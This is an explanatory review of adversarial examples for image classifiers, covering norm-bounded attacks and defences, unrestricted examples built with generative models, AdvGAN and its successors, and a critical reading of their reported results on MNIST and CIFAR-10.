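# Adversarial images made with generative models: AdvGAN, natural adversarial examples and their limits for sequential decisions

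## Background: adversarial examples, distance limits and generative models

An adversarial example is an input that a machine-learning model gets wrong but a person would judge correctly. Such examples became widely known through photographs with a faint pattern added. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014) describes an image-recognition network that classified a panda as a gibbon after the photograph's pixel values were changed by about the smallest step an 8-bit image can record. Most later research used a mathematical norm to keep the changes small. Other work keeps the image plausible by using a generative model, a network that produces new images resembling its training data. Much of that work drops the size limit, so the content may change visibly. For example, a digit may appear in different handwriting, or a stop sign in another typeface.

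Researchers do not fully agree on the definition of an adversarial example. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, prefers to count every input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not the mistake happens. The narrower definition counts only inputs on which the model and a person disagree. Much of the difficulty in testing comes from having to find out what the person would say.

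The usual target is an image classifier, which Serban, Poll and Visser (2018) define in *Adversarial Examples* as a function $f:\mathbb{R}^n \to \{1,\dots,k\}$ that takes the $n$ pixel values of an image and returns one of $k$ class labels. For MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits on which many of these methods were first tested, $n$ is 28 × 28 = 784 and $k$ is 10. Each MNIST pixel value ranges from 0 (no ink) to 1 (full ink). Training adjusts the network's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss $L(\theta,x,y)$, which is large when the network assigns low confidence to the true label $y$ of image $x$. An attacker can instead hold the parameters fixed and adjust the pixels to raise the loss.

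An untargeted attack succeeds if the classifier gives any wrong label, $f(x') \neq y$. A targeted attack succeeds only if the classifier gives a particular wrong label $t$, $f(x') = t$. Goodfellow gives the example of an intruder at a door with face recognition, who needs a targeted attack because the system must mistake him for someone who has access.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker has the target model's architecture and parameters throughout, and so can compute gradients. In a black-box attack, the attacker can see only the model's outputs. *Generating Adversarial Examples with Adversarial Networks* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2018) adds a semi-whitebox setting, in which the attacker needs the model's internals only while training a generator and can then produce adversarial examples without them. Goodfellow warns that papers use "black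 box" inconsistently. In some, the attacker can send queries and read class probabilities, while in others the attacker has no contact with the model and must build a substitute, hoping that images that fool the substitute also fool the target. A black-box success rate is hard to interpret unless the paper states which kind of access the attacker had.

### Attacks and defences within a distance limit

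A norm assigns a size to a change. For a change $v$ with one entry per pixel, the $\ell_p$ norm is

$$\|v\|_p = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{n} |v_i|^p\Big)^{1/p}.$$

With $p = 2$ this is ordinary Euclidean length. The $\ell_\infty$ norm is the largest change to any single pixel, however many pixels change. A norm-bounded attack must keep $\|x' - x\| \le \varepsilon$ for a fixed $\varepsilon$. The images that satisfy this condition form the norm ball around $x$.

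The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and his co-authors introduced in 2014, takes a single step:

$$x' = x + \varepsilon\,\mathrm{sign}\big(\nabla_x L(\theta,x,y)\big).$$

The fast gradient sign method moves every pixel by $\varepsilon$ in whichever direction raises the loss. Goodfellow and colleagues attribute its success to many small effects adding up. If a linear model has $n$ weights of average magnitude $m$, changing each pixel by $\varepsilon$ in the direction of its weight's sign shifts the output by $\varepsilon m n$. That shift grows with the number of pixels, while the $\ell_\infty$ size of the change stays at $\varepsilon$. With $\varepsilon = 0.25$ on MNIST, one of their networks misclassified 89.4% of the altered digits.

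Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the FGSM step at a smaller size and, after each step, moves the image back to the nearest point inside the norm ball. In *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017) started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of several test images and found that the runs ended at very similar loss values. They conjectured from this that no other gradient-based attack would do much better.

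Adversarial training feeds such attacks back into training. Goodfellow and colleagues mixed FGSM images into each step, and the error rate on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Mądry and colleagues state the general problem as

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon} L(\theta, x+\delta, y)\Big],$$

where the inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. A certified defence goes further and supplies a proof: for a given image, no change within $\varepsilon$ can alter the predicted class. The proof covers one norm and one value of $\varepsilon$, and Goodfellow points out that it gives no protection outside that ball.

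### Where distance and meaning come apart

The norm limit is meant to avoid having people label every new image, which is slow and expensive. A tester needs an image's true label to score a classifier on it, and can copy that label from a labelled image if the two are close enough. Ideally, the limit $\varepsilon$ would be as large as possible without allowing changes that alter the class; Goodfellow calls it a common misconception that the aim is to keep changes invisible. Copying labels therefore depends on whether a norm can distinguish changes that alter the class from those that do not.

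An $\ell_\infty$ limit of 0.3, the usual one for MNIST, can allow plainly visible noise while forbidding a shift that no reader would notice. Suppose an MNIST image contains a vertical stroke 2 pixels wide and 20 tall. Shifting the stroke one pixel sideways takes one column of 20 pixels from full ink to none and another from none to full, so 40 pixels change by 1. The $\ell_\infty$ size of this change is 1 and the $\ell_2$ size is $\sqrt{40}$, about 6.3. If the stroke instead stays in place and every pixel changes by 0.3, with blank pixels darkened and inked ones lightened in a speckled pattern, the $\ell_\infty$ size is only 0.3 and the $\ell_2$ size is $0.3 \times \sqrt{784} = 8.4$. The table compares these two changes with distances that Goodfellow measured on MNIST, leaving out the 1s because many of them look like 7s.

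| Change | Does the digit change? | $\ell_\infty$ | $\ell_2$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stroke shifted by one pixel | No | 1 | 6.3 |
| 0.3 on every pixel | No | 0.3 | 8.4 |
| Random noise of up to 0.3 per pixel | No | 0.3 | 4.8 |
| Closest pair of different digits by $\ell_2$ (a 4 and a 9) | Yes | 1.0 | 2.83 |
| Closest pair of different digits by $\ell_\infty$ (a 4 and a 9) | Yes | 0.76 | 3.82 |

Switching to $\ell_2$ does not fix the problem, because a limit of 7 would allow both the shifted stroke and the change from a 4 to a 9. Goodfellow is more favourable to $\ell_\infty$. It allows a good deal of noise while keeping different digits apart, because an attacker who can change each pixel by at most 0.3 cannot fully erase or draw a stroke. On this evidence, it is the best of the simple norms for copying labels between MNIST images. He still describes the norm ball as a toy game for basic research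 and expects real attackers to ignore it.

Engstrom, Tran and colleagues (2017), in *Exploring the Landscape of Spatial Robustness*, tested small shifts and rotations, which don't change which digit an image shows but can exceed the distance limit. They searched a grid of shifts of up to 3 pixels in each direction for one that caused an error. An ordinary MNIST network kept 89.80% accuracy under the worst such shift. A network with adversarial training under an $\ell_\infty$ limit kept only 34.13%, although its accuracy on unaltered digits was 98.65%. When the attacker could also rotate the digit by up to 30 degrees, accuracy fell to 26.02% for the ordinary network and 1.20% for the adversarially trained one. Gradient-based search missed most of these errors, and the ordinary network kept 79.84% accuracy against it, compared with 26.02% against the grid search. An attack that works well inside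 a norm ball can therefore make a network look more robust than it is to changes outside the ball.

The limit also fails in the opposite way, by allowing changes that do alter the class. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) altered MNIST digits to bring them closer to nearby images of a different class while staying inside the $\ell_\infty$ ball, and asked 40 people to label the results. They counted a change as successful when at least 70% of the labellers agreed on a new digit. At a limit of 0.3, their program succeeded on 21% of images, and one of the researchers, editing digits by hand, on 26%. At 0.4, the rates were 37% and 88%.

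A certified classifier can mislabel these images even though its proof is correct. Tramèr and colleagues tested a model with a certified accuracy of at least 87% on MNIST at a limit of 0.4. Its output matched the human labels on 12% of the hand-edited digits. The prediction stayed constant, as the proof guarantees, but the edits had changed the digit. A limit of 0.4 is too large for some digits. An image halfway between Goodfellow's closest 4 and 9 differs from each by at most 0.38 on any pixel, so no classifier can label both digits correctly and also keep its prediction constant within 0.4 of each.

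Most of this evidence comes from MNIST, which Tramèr and colleagues chose because it was then the only image task on which models resisted large norm-bounded changes. The mismatch also occurs outside digit images. In one of their ImageNet examples, pasting a pineapple over a goldfinch changes the photograph by an $\ell_2$ distance of 19, while random noise of the same size is imperceptible.

*Should Adversarial Attacks Use Pixel p-Norm?* (2019) reports a behavioural experiment on the smallest image changes that people notice. None of the distance measures tested, including a structural-similarity index and distances between a network's internal representations, matched human judgement well. A better measure is also likely to be hard to find in principle. If some distance always placed images of the same class closer together than images of different classes, giving each image the label of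 its nearest labelled neighbour would classify everything correctly. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that finding such a distance is as hard as solving the classification task itself.

### Adversarial examples without a distance limit

Song, Kushman and colleagues (2018), in *Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models*, drop the distance from the definition and refer directly to human judgement. Let $\mathcal{O}$ be the set of images that look realistic to people, and let the oracle $o$ be a function that returns the class people would assign to any image in $\mathcal{O}$. Let $\mathcal{T}$ be a set of test images. The perturbation-based adversarial examples for a classifier $f$ are

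$$\mathcal{A}_p = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : \text{some } x' \in \mathcal{T} \text{ has } \|x-x'\| \le \varepsilon \text{ and } f(x')=o(x')=o(x)\neq f(x)\}.$$

In words, $x$ lies near a correctly classified test image, people assign both images to the same class, and the classifier gets $x$ wrong. The unrestricted adversarial examples are

$$\mathcal{A}_u = \{x \in \mathcal{O} : o(x) \neq f(x)\}.$$

The set $\mathcal{A}_u$ contains every realistic image with $o(x) \neq f(x)$. Every member of $\mathcal{A}_p$ meets this condition, so $\mathcal{A}_p$ lies inside $\mathcal{A}_u$, but the two sets are not equal. For example, a digit whose stroke has moved by one pixel may belong to $\mathcal{A}_u$ while lying outside every norm ball of radius 0.3. The edited digits of Tramèr and colleagues also belong to $\mathcal{A}_u$ when the model kept the old label, because people now read a different digit.

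Under the wider definition, a mistake on an ordinary test image counts as an unrestricted adversarial example, so the useful measure of a classifier is how easily an attacker can produce such examples, not whether a few exist. The definition also means that the tester can no longer copy a label from a neighbouring image. The true class has to come from people or from a generative model that reliably produces the requested class.

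### Generative adversarial networks

A generative adversarial network (GAN) consists of two networks with opposed training objectives. The generator $G$ turns a list of random numbers $z$, the latent code, into an image $G(z)$. The discriminator $D$ takes an image and outputs a probability that the image is real. Their joint objective is

$$\min_G \max_D \; \mathbb{E}_x[\log D(x)] + \mathbb{E}_z[\log(1 - D(G(z)))].$$

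Training the discriminator raises this quantity by pushing $D$ towards 1 on real images and towards 0 on generated ones. Training the generator lowers it by changing the generated images until $D$ scores them as real. The two updates alternate, and in the ideal case the discriminator can no longer distinguish generated images from real ones. AdvGAN, Xiao and colleagues' method, keeps this objective but replaces $G(z)$ with $x + G(x)$, a real image plus a perturbation that the generator computes from that image.

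GAN training is often unstable, so Song and colleagues use the Wasserstein variant to stabilize it. In this variant, the discriminator, called a critic, outputs an unbounded score instead of a probability. Training the critic widens the gap between its average scores on real and generated images, and training the generator narrows that gap. Because the critic could widen the gap without limit just by scaling up its scores, the objective includes a penalty, $(\|\nabla_{\tilde{x}} D(\tilde{x})\|_2 - 1)^2$, that keeps the slope of the score near 1 at points $\tilde{x}$ on straight lines between real and generated images.

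An attacker can alter an image by changing its code $z$ in the latent space, the space of all codes, rather than editing its pixels directly. A small step in $z$ can slant a digit or thicken its stroke, and either change may be large when measured pixel by pixel. Several attacks search the latent space for a code whose image the target model misclassifies.

A plain GAN offers no control over the class of the images it generates. Song and colleagues therefore use an auxiliary classifier GAN, whose generator $g(z,y)$ receives a label $y$ along with the code $z$. A further classifier learns to predict the labels of both real and generated images, and the generator's objective rewards images that this classifier assigns to $y$. If the generator were perfect, its outputs would cover the whole of $\mathcal{O}$, and an attacker could find every unrestricted adversarial example by looking for pairs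 $(z,y)$ with $f(g(z,y)) \neq y$. Real generators sometimes produce a malformed digit or one of the wrong class, so $y$ may not be the image's true class, and an apparent error by the target model may be an error by the generator. Diffusion models, which build an image by removing noise in many small steps, can replace the generator, but they can make the same errors.

### Agents that act over time

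Reinforcement learning trains an agent to choose a series of actions. At each time $t$, the environment is in a state $s_t$, the agent takes an action $a_t$ and receives a reward $r_t$, and the next state follows the transition probabilities $P(s_{t+1} \mid s_t, a_t)$. The policy $\pi$ is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes, which may be a camera image or a game screen that shows only part of the state. The return of an episode is the total reward, often discounted as $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$ with $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, so that later rewards count for less. The action-value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return when the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. The difference $Q^\pi(s,a) - Q^\pi(s,b)$ measures how much expected return the agent loses by taking $b$ once instead of $a$. This loss can be zero, or as large as the difference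 between winning and losing a game. Image attacks can be used against agents that observe images. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues, 2019) describes experiments in which Huang and colleagues used FGSM to alter the screens of Atari games such as Pong, and the agents then took worse actions.

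## Training a network to produce perturbations: AdvGAN

FGSM and PGD need gradients from the target model for every new image they perturb. AdvGAN moves that work into a training phase. Xiao and colleagues train a generator on many images, and it can then turn any new image into an attack in a single forward pass. They also added a discriminator to make the altered images look realistic. The evidence for speed is good, but the evidence for realism is harder to interpret because every example they report also had to stay within an $\ell_\infty$ limit.

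### The generator and its three losses

The generator $G$ receives an image $x$ and outputs a perturbation $G(x)$ of the same size. The discriminator $D$ scores how closely the sum $x' = x + G(x)$ resembles a real image of the original class, and the target model $f$, whose parameters stay fixed, classifies $x'$. Gradients from both networks flow back into the generator.

A fooling loss measures how far the target model is from giving the attacker's chosen class $t$:

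$$L_{\text{adv}} = \mathbb{E}_x\,\ell_f(x + G(x),\, t).$$

In their experiments, Xiao and colleagues take $\ell_f$ from an earlier attack by Carlini and Wagner. If $f(x')_i$ is the score that the target model gives to class $i$, then

$$\ell_f = \max\Big(\max_{i \neq t} f(x')_i - f(x')_t,\; \kappa\Big), \qquad \kappa = 0.$$

This is the lead that the best other class holds over $t$, and it drops to zero once $t$ has the highest score. Using $-\kappa$ in place of $\kappa$, as Wiyatno and colleagues do for a related attack, trains the network to make $t$ win by a margin. With a positive $\kappa$ in the formula above, the loss would stop decreasing before $t$ had the highest score.

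The GAN loss is the background section's objective applied to $x + G(x)$:

$$L_{\text{GAN}} = \mathbb{E}_x \log D(x) + \mathbb{E}_x \log\big(1 - D(x + G(x))\big).$$

For stability, the experiments use a version with squared errors instead of logarithms. A hinge loss penalizes perturbations whose $\ell_2$ size exceeds a chosen value $c$ and ignores smaller ones:

$$L_{\text{hinge}} = \mathbb{E}_x \max\big(0,\; \|G(x)\|_2 - c\big).$$

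The full objective is the weighted sum

$$L = L_{\text{adv}} + \alpha L_{\text{GAN}} + \beta L_{\text{hinge}}.$$

Training the generator lowers $L$, and training the discriminator raises it.

Suppose the image shows a 3 and the attacker wants the target model to output 8. The invented numbers below show the loss for this image early in training and some steps later, with $c = 3$, $\alpha = 0.5$ and $\beta = 0.2$.

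| Quantity | Early | Later |
|---|---|---|
| Target model's score for 3 | 4.0 | 3.1 |
| Target model's score for 8 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
| Fooling loss | 1.5 | 0 |
| $D(x)$ | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| $D(x + G(x))$ | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| GAN loss | −0.462 | −0.703 |
| $\|G(x)\|_2$ | 3.5 | 3.2 |
| Hinge loss | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Weighted sum | 1.369 | −0.312 |

The early sum is $1.5 + 0.5 \times (-0.462) + 0.2 \times 0.5 = 1.369$, and most of it comes from the fooling loss. Later, the target model outputs 8 and the fooling loss is zero, so this image pushes the generator only towards a smaller and more realistic perturbation. Once the perturbation's size falls below 3, only the discriminator still affects the generator. If a later update returns the digit to class 3, the fooling loss rises again. The discriminator trains at the same time and may learn to recognize the altered 3, which lowers $D(x + G(x))$ and gives the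 generator a new error to correct.

### An earlier generator without a discriminator

Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, had already trained feed-forward networks to attack a classifier. Their objective adds the $\ell_2$ distance between the original and altered images, weighted by $\beta$, to a term that compares the classifier's output on the altered image with a reranked copy of its output on the original. They make the copy by setting the target class to 1.5 times the highest probability and rescaling everything to sum to 1. For example, if a classifier gives an image of a 3 the probabilities 0.80 for 3, 0.15 for 8 and 0.05 for 7, and the target is 7, the network is trained to make the classifier output about 0.56 for 7, 0.37 for 3 and 0.07 for 8. The other classes keep their order, which is meant to discourage unnecessary changes to the image. Training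 needs no true labels, because the reranked copy is computed from the classifier's own output.

On MNIST, Baluja and Fischer trained a separate network for each of the ten target digits and varied $\beta$, the weight on distance from the original image. With their deepest design, the average success rate was 66.6% at $\beta = 0.010$, 82.5% at 0.005 and 91.4% at 0.001. The digits lost fidelity as $\beta$ fell. They set no fixed limit on the norm of the changes, so a higher success rate may only reflect larger changes.

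One of their experiments shows how misleading a success rate can be when nobody checks whether the altered images still show their original class. They gave each of 1,000 digits separately to all ten networks, and all ten attacks succeeded on 283 digits. When they chained the networks, so that each altered the previous one's output, all ten succeeded on 741. But by the end of the chain, most images were severely degraded and usually unrecognizable. An unrecognizable digit is not an adversarial example, because a person would not classify it correctly either.

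On photographs from ImageNet, some of their networks learned to add almost the same patch to every image. One that targeted the class "soccer ball" drew part of a ball in the lower-left corner each time. An $\ell_2$ penalty can stay small despite a concentrated patch if the rest of the image hardly changes. A discriminator could learn to spot a ball that appears in every altered image, which is one reason to expect AdvGAN's discriminator to help.

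Xiao and colleagues tested this on MNIST by removing parts of their loss while holding the perturbation to the same limit of 0.3. A loss made of the fooling term and a plain $\ell_2$ penalty, similar to that of Baluja and Fischer, gave a success rate of 86.2%. Replacing the plain penalty with the hinge raised the rate to 91.1%, and adding the discriminator to complete the full loss raised it to 98.3%. The hinge probably helps because it does not penalize perturbations smaller than $c$. It is less clear why requiring realistic images would make the attack succeed more often, and the experiment does not explain this. The 86.2% version also omits the reranking step, so it is not a full test of Baluja and Fischer's method.

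In a later ablation on small colour photographs, Xie, Wu and He (2024), in *NODE-AdvGAN*, used the same three losses with a new generator and varied the weights $\alpha$ and $\beta$ from 1 down to 0.0001. Giving more weight to the fooling loss raised the success rate, while the GAN and hinge losses kept the image closer to the original. The best average of success and similarity came at $\alpha = \beta = 0.01$. Unlike on MNIST, the discriminator acted as a constraint that lowered the success rate somewhat, so the seven-point gain on MNIST may not carry over to other data.

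### Speed, and the cost of training

AdvGAN produced 1,000 adversarial examples in less than 0.01 seconds. FGSM took 0.06 seconds, and Carlini and Wagner's optimization attack, which searches for a separate perturbation for each image, took more than three hours. Xie and colleagues timed 10,000 images on a different target model and measured 0.12 seconds for AdvGAN, 2.60 for FGSM and 17.10 for a ten-step iterative form of FGSM.

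None of these times includes training the generator. Xie and colleagues trained for 150 passes over the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. That sends 7.5 million altered images through the target model. A ten-step iterative attack sends each image through ten times, so by this count a generator saves computation only after about 750,000 attacked images. Someone testing 10,000 images would use less computation with the iterative attack. The generator has a clearer advantage over the three-hour optimization attack, or when the attacker will lose access to the target and must prepare in advance.

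Xiao and colleagues' loss fixes the target class $t$, and the generator takes only $x$ as input, so a tester who wants to try all ten target digits must train ten generators.

They also suggest that fast generation could speed up adversarial training. But adversarial training keeps changing the target model, so a generator trained against an early version may stop working. Baluja and Fischer proposed handling this by monitoring the success of each of their own attack networks during training and replacing any that fail with newly trained ones. They estimated that training an attack network takes hours, while training the ImageNet classifier takes weeks, but they did not try the procedure.

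### Attacking a model through its outputs

A generator trained against one classifier often does poorly against others. Baluja and Fischer found that one of their MNIST attacks succeeded on 82.5% of images against the classifier used in training, but on only 7.7% to 28.9% against four other classifiers. One of those four had the same architecture and differed only in its random starting weights. Training against three classifiers at once raised the success rates on the two left out of training from 15.7% to 34.7% and from 28.9% to 64.1%.

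In AdvGAN's black-box form, the attacker instead builds a copy of the model under attack, $b$. In static distillation, the attacker collects images that were not in $b$'s training data, queries $b$ on them, and trains a local network $f$ to reproduce its output probabilities. The attacker then trains AdvGAN against $f$ and uses the perturbations on $b$.

This often fails because the copy has learned to agree with the target only on ordinary images. The generator looks for images on which the copy outputs $t$, and many of these exploit errors that the copy alone makes. Dynamic distillation corrects such errors by alternating two steps:

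1. Train the generator and discriminator against the current copy.
2. Query the target on the newly altered images, then retrain the copy on the target's answers to both the ordinary and the altered images.

Suppose the copy gives an altered image of a 3 a probability of 0.90 of being an 8 and 0.10 of being a 3, while the target gives 0.05 and 0.95. The copy is trained to lower the cross-entropy between the two outputs, which is about 2.2 here and would be 0.2 if the copy matched the target. Retraining therefore corrects the copy strongly on this image, and in the next round the generator must find a perturbation that fools the corrected copy.

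Xiao and colleagues report these success rates for the two procedures:

| Target model | Static | Dynamic |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST model A | 30.7% | 93.4% |
| MNIST model B | 66.6% | 90.1% |
| MNIST model C | 87.3% | 94.0% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 10.3% | 78.5% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet | 13.3% | 81.8% |

On both CIFAR-10 models, dynamic distillation raises the attack's success rate from below half to above half. The MNIST results vary more. Static distillation already works well against model C, probably because the local copy had the same architecture. An attacker who guesses the architecture correctly therefore gains less from the extra queries.

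These rates assume that the attacker can see the target's output probabilities, not just the predicted label, and can query the target on new altered images in every round. Xiao and colleagues don't report the number of queries, so their results do not show how well the attack would work against a service that charges for queries or limits them. Another early attacker network built for black-box use was similarly effective. It reduced accuracy from 99.4% to 0.77% on MNIST and from 91.4% to 6.8% on CIFAR-10, according to *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018).

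### Results on defended models

AdvGAN succeeded far less often against adversarially trained networks. Xiao and colleagues tested five architectures with three defences each, and success rates ranged from 5.6% to 29.5%. Against undefended networks, AdvGAN reached 98.3% in the MNIST ablation and 99.3% on the CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet.

These success rates are for an attacker who did not know about the defence. Xiao and colleagues trained each generator against the undefended network, then showed the images to a defended network of the same architecture. They call this setting semi-whitebox, but the attacker had no access to the parameters of the network that received the images. The test therefore measures how well perturbations transfer from an undefended network to a defended one. A generator trained against the defended network might do much better, so a success rate of 5.6% does not mean that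 the defence stops 94.4% of attacks. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that this threat model is weaker and use it to compare attacks.

Wiyatno and colleagues object that the defences used only FGSM examples in their adversarial training, so the results may not extend to stronger defences. This is true of two of the three defences. One trains on FGSM images made for the network itself, and the other adds FGSM images made for other networks. But the objection is wrong about the third, because the AdvGAN paper also tests the iterative adversarial training proposed by Mądry and colleagues, which the review lists just before making the criticism. The success rates under iterative adversarial training were as follows.

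| Network | FGSM | Carlini and Wagner | AdvGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST model A | 4.4% | 3.0% | 5.6% |
| MNIST model B | 9.0% | 3.0% | 6.6% |
| MNIST model C | 1.6% | 1.9% | 12.6% |
| CIFAR-10 ResNet | 22.8% | 21.4% | 29.5% |
| CIFAR-10 Wide ResNet | 14.9% | 13.9% | 20.8% |

AdvGAN had the highest rate in four of these five rows and in all ten comparisons involving the other two defences. The exception is model B, where FGSM did better, although the paper's text describes AdvGAN as ahead throughout. All three attacks look strongest on CIFAR-10, but some of these successes may be mistakes that the networks would have made anyway. Adversarial training often lowers accuracy on ordinary photographs, and the results don't include the defended networks' accuracy on unaltered images.

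In the black-box version of the test, AdvGAN succeeded on 10.3% to 12.2% of MNIST images, while FGSM and the Carlini and Wagner attack succeeded on 2.4% to 3.5%. The comparison is uneven because AdvGAN used a distilled copy of model B, built by querying it, whereas the other two attacks used perturbations made for model A and had no information about model B.

### The MNIST challenge

Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *MNIST challenge*, invited researchers to attack a network that had undergone iterative adversarial training. They published its architecture and training code but kept its parameters secret. An entry consisted of all 10,000 MNIST test digits, with each pixel changed by at most 0.3. The leaderboard ranks attacks by the network's remaining accuracy, so a lower figure means a stronger attack.

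AdvGAN's entry is still first on the black-box leaderboard, which closed in October 2017. It left the secret network with 92.76% accuracy, meaning that the network misread 7.24% of the altered digits. The abstract of the AdvGAN paper says that the attack placed first "with 92.76% accuracy", which a reader could easily mistake for the attack's success rate. The attack did not cause all of the errors, since a similarly trained network that Engstrom and colleagues tested misread 1.35% of unaltered digits.

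The 88.93% figure comes from a different network, which the organizers had released in full, so AdvGAN could train against it directly, causing an error rate of 11.07%. The table lists both results alongside those of other attacks.

| Network under attack | Attack | Accuracy left | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secret network, parameters hidden | AdvGAN | 92.76% | 7.24% |
| Secret network, parameters hidden | PGD against three similar networks | 93.54% | 6.46% |
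| Public network | AdvGAN | 88.93% | 11.07% |
| Public network | Carlini and Wagner's optimization attack | 91.69% | 8.31% |
| Public network | PGD, as Xiao and colleagues ran it | 93.66% | 6.34% |
| Secret network, after release | PGD, 100 steps and 50 random starts | 89.62% | 10.38% |
| Secret network, after release | Guided Local Attack (August 2021) | 88.00% | 12.00% |

After the black-box contest, Madry and colleagues released the secret parameters and opened a white-box leaderboard, which stopped taking entries in May 2022. AdvGAN does not appear on it. Twelve entries reduced the network's accuracy below AdvGAN's 88.93%, though AdvGAN's figure comes from a different network, so the scores are only roughly comparable. PGD with many random starts also comes within a point of AdvGAN's result. AdvGAN's lead of almost five points over PGD on the public network is therefore partly due to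 a weak PGD baseline.

The black-box result is also weak evidence about dynamic distillation. The contest was for transfer attacks, and entrants received the network's predictions only after emailing a finished set of digits. They therefore could not query it at every step of training, which dynamic distillation requires.

### How far AdvGAN goes beyond norms

AdvGAN's objective contains no $\ell_\infty$ limit, only a soft $\ell_2$ penalty, so its generator could produce large changes if the discriminator classified the results as real. Xiao and colleagues report no such case. Their changes stayed within 0.3 per pixel on MNIST and within 8 on CIFAR-10, where pixel values run from 0 to 255. On photographs like those in ImageNet, the limit was 0.01, which is about 2.5 on the 0-to-255 scale if it assumes pixel values from 0 to 1. The discriminator affects which perturbation the generator produces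 inside the norm ball but does not replace that limit.

A classifier's resistance to AdvGAN is therefore no evidence that it can withstand changes outside that limit. At a limit of 0.3, for example, AdvGAN cannot shift a fully inked stroke by one pixel. Under Song and colleagues' definitions, AdvGAN's successes are perturbation-based adversarial examples if people still see the original class.

It is also unclear how much the discriminator improves the images. Workers in Xiao and colleagues' human study found the altered photographs about as realistic as the originals, but a change of 0.01 per pixel would be hard to see even without a discriminator. Xiao and colleagues also observe that their MNIST perturbations tend to highlight the strokes of the digit. This is weak evidence that the discriminator helps, because Baluja and Fischer's networks had no discriminator and also left the empty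 regions alone.

Xie and colleagues limited every attack to a change of 15/255 per pixel and measured how closely the altered images resembled the originals on a structural-similarity index, where 1 means identical. Iterative FGSM, a simpler attack, scored 0.942 against a CIFAR-10 network called VGG16, while AdvGAN scored 0.824. AdvGAN fooled the network more often, 97.1% against 90.5%. The index measures closeness to the original, not realism, and it matched human judgement poorly in the 2019 behavioural experiment. Even so, the result shows that adding a discriminator does not guarantee a less visible change.

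### Later generators

In *AdvGAN++*, Mangla, Jandial and colleagues (2019) gave the generator random noise and the image's features from the target model's last convolutional layer, instead of the image itself. They reasoned that small changes disturb these features more easily than they disturb the pixels. The generator outputs a complete altered image rather than a perturbation to add. The loss combines a GAN term, the probability that the target assigns to the true class, and the $\ell_2$ distance from the original.

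On undefended networks, AdvGAN++ raised the success rate from AdvGAN's 97.9% to 98.4% on MNIST, and from 94.7% to 97.2% on a CIFAR-10 ResNet. The reported gains on defended networks are larger, but Mangla and colleagues mistakenly swapped AdvGAN's results for ensemble and iterative training. On the Wide ResNet, for example, they compare their 43.2% under iterative training with 13.9%, but AdvGAN's figure for that defence was 20.8%. With the correct figures, AdvGAN++ is still ahead in every case, though by different amounts.

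AdvGAN++ has a less definite norm limit than AdvGAN. The problem statement requires $\|x - x_{\text{adv}}\|_p < \epsilon$, but the loss only penalizes $\ell_2$ distance, and the paper gives no value of $\epsilon$ for its experiments. The higher success rates could therefore partly come from larger changes to the images. AdvGAN++ also loses a practical advantage of AdvGAN, because its generator needs the target's internal features for every new image. The attacker must therefore keep access to the target model up to its last convolutional layer.

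NODE-AdvGAN keeps AdvGAN's losses and a strict $\ell_\infty$ limit but replaces the generator. Xie and colleagues start from the observation that iterative attacks move an image in small steps, each following a hand-written rule. They train a network $N$ to supply the rule, in the form of a differential equation

$$\frac{dh}{dt} = N(h(t), t), \qquad h(0) = x,$$

where $h(T)$ is the altered image. In practice, they apply the network five times and add a small part of its output to the image each time. They then clip the total change to 15/255 per pixel.

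In white-box tests on CIFAR-10, the new generator raised the success rate from 74.7% to 87.1% on one network and by less than three points on two others. An iterative attack with no generator reached 97.5% on one of those two, well above either generator. For targeted attacks, the average success rate rose from 85.5% to 96.9%, while the iterative attacks reached only 14.5% to 22.1%. Those rates are low for white-box attacks with a limit of 15/255, so poorly tuned baselines may explain part of the gap.

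The larger gain came from a change in training that also works for the original AdvGAN. Xie and colleagues clip perturbations to 10/255 while training the generator and to 15/255 when testing it. They suggest that the tighter limit makes the generator rely on patterns that many classifiers share. When a generator trained against VGG16 attacked a different CIFAR-10 network, the success rate rose from 45.6% to 71.2%. However, they chose 10/255 by measuring success on several of the networks they later used to report transfer, so an attacker without access to those networks would have to guess the value.

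Other research has also focused on transfer. *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification* (2026), a review and benchmark, describes a method called CDTP that trains its generator on paintings or cartoons and then attacks classifiers of ordinary photographs. CDTP enforces a norm limit by projecting the generator's unbounded output back into the allowed range. Another method, LTP, trains its generator to push the classifier's internal features for the altered image as far as possible from those for the original. More recent generators in the review target particular frequencies in the image or features from networks trained without labels. In the benchmark, such attacks worked across different kinds of classifiers, but their strength depended heavily on what the generator was trained to disrupt.

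*NAT* (2025) trains each generator to disrupt a single neuron, where earlier generators disturbed a whole layer, so different generators learn different perturbations. One generator improved transfer by over 14% between different types of model and by 4% between different kinds of image. An attacker can also try several generators in turn, which gave a significant further gain with fewer than ten queries to the target model, far fewer than dynamic distillation needs.

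Generators have also been used to attack detectors of synthetic images, which classify images as "real" or "generated". *Tricking Synthetic Image Detectors with Amortized Generative Attacks* (2026) presents Tricker, an attack model that is trained on the output of some image generators and then tested on images from a generator left out of training. Detectors often missed these images too, which suggests that Tricker exploits weaknesses in the detector rather than quirks of one image generator. One detector, D³, was more robust on images from a generator called BigGAN. The true class in this task is known without human labeling, because a synthetic image is still synthetic however much it is altered.

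## Searching a latent space for natural adversarial examples

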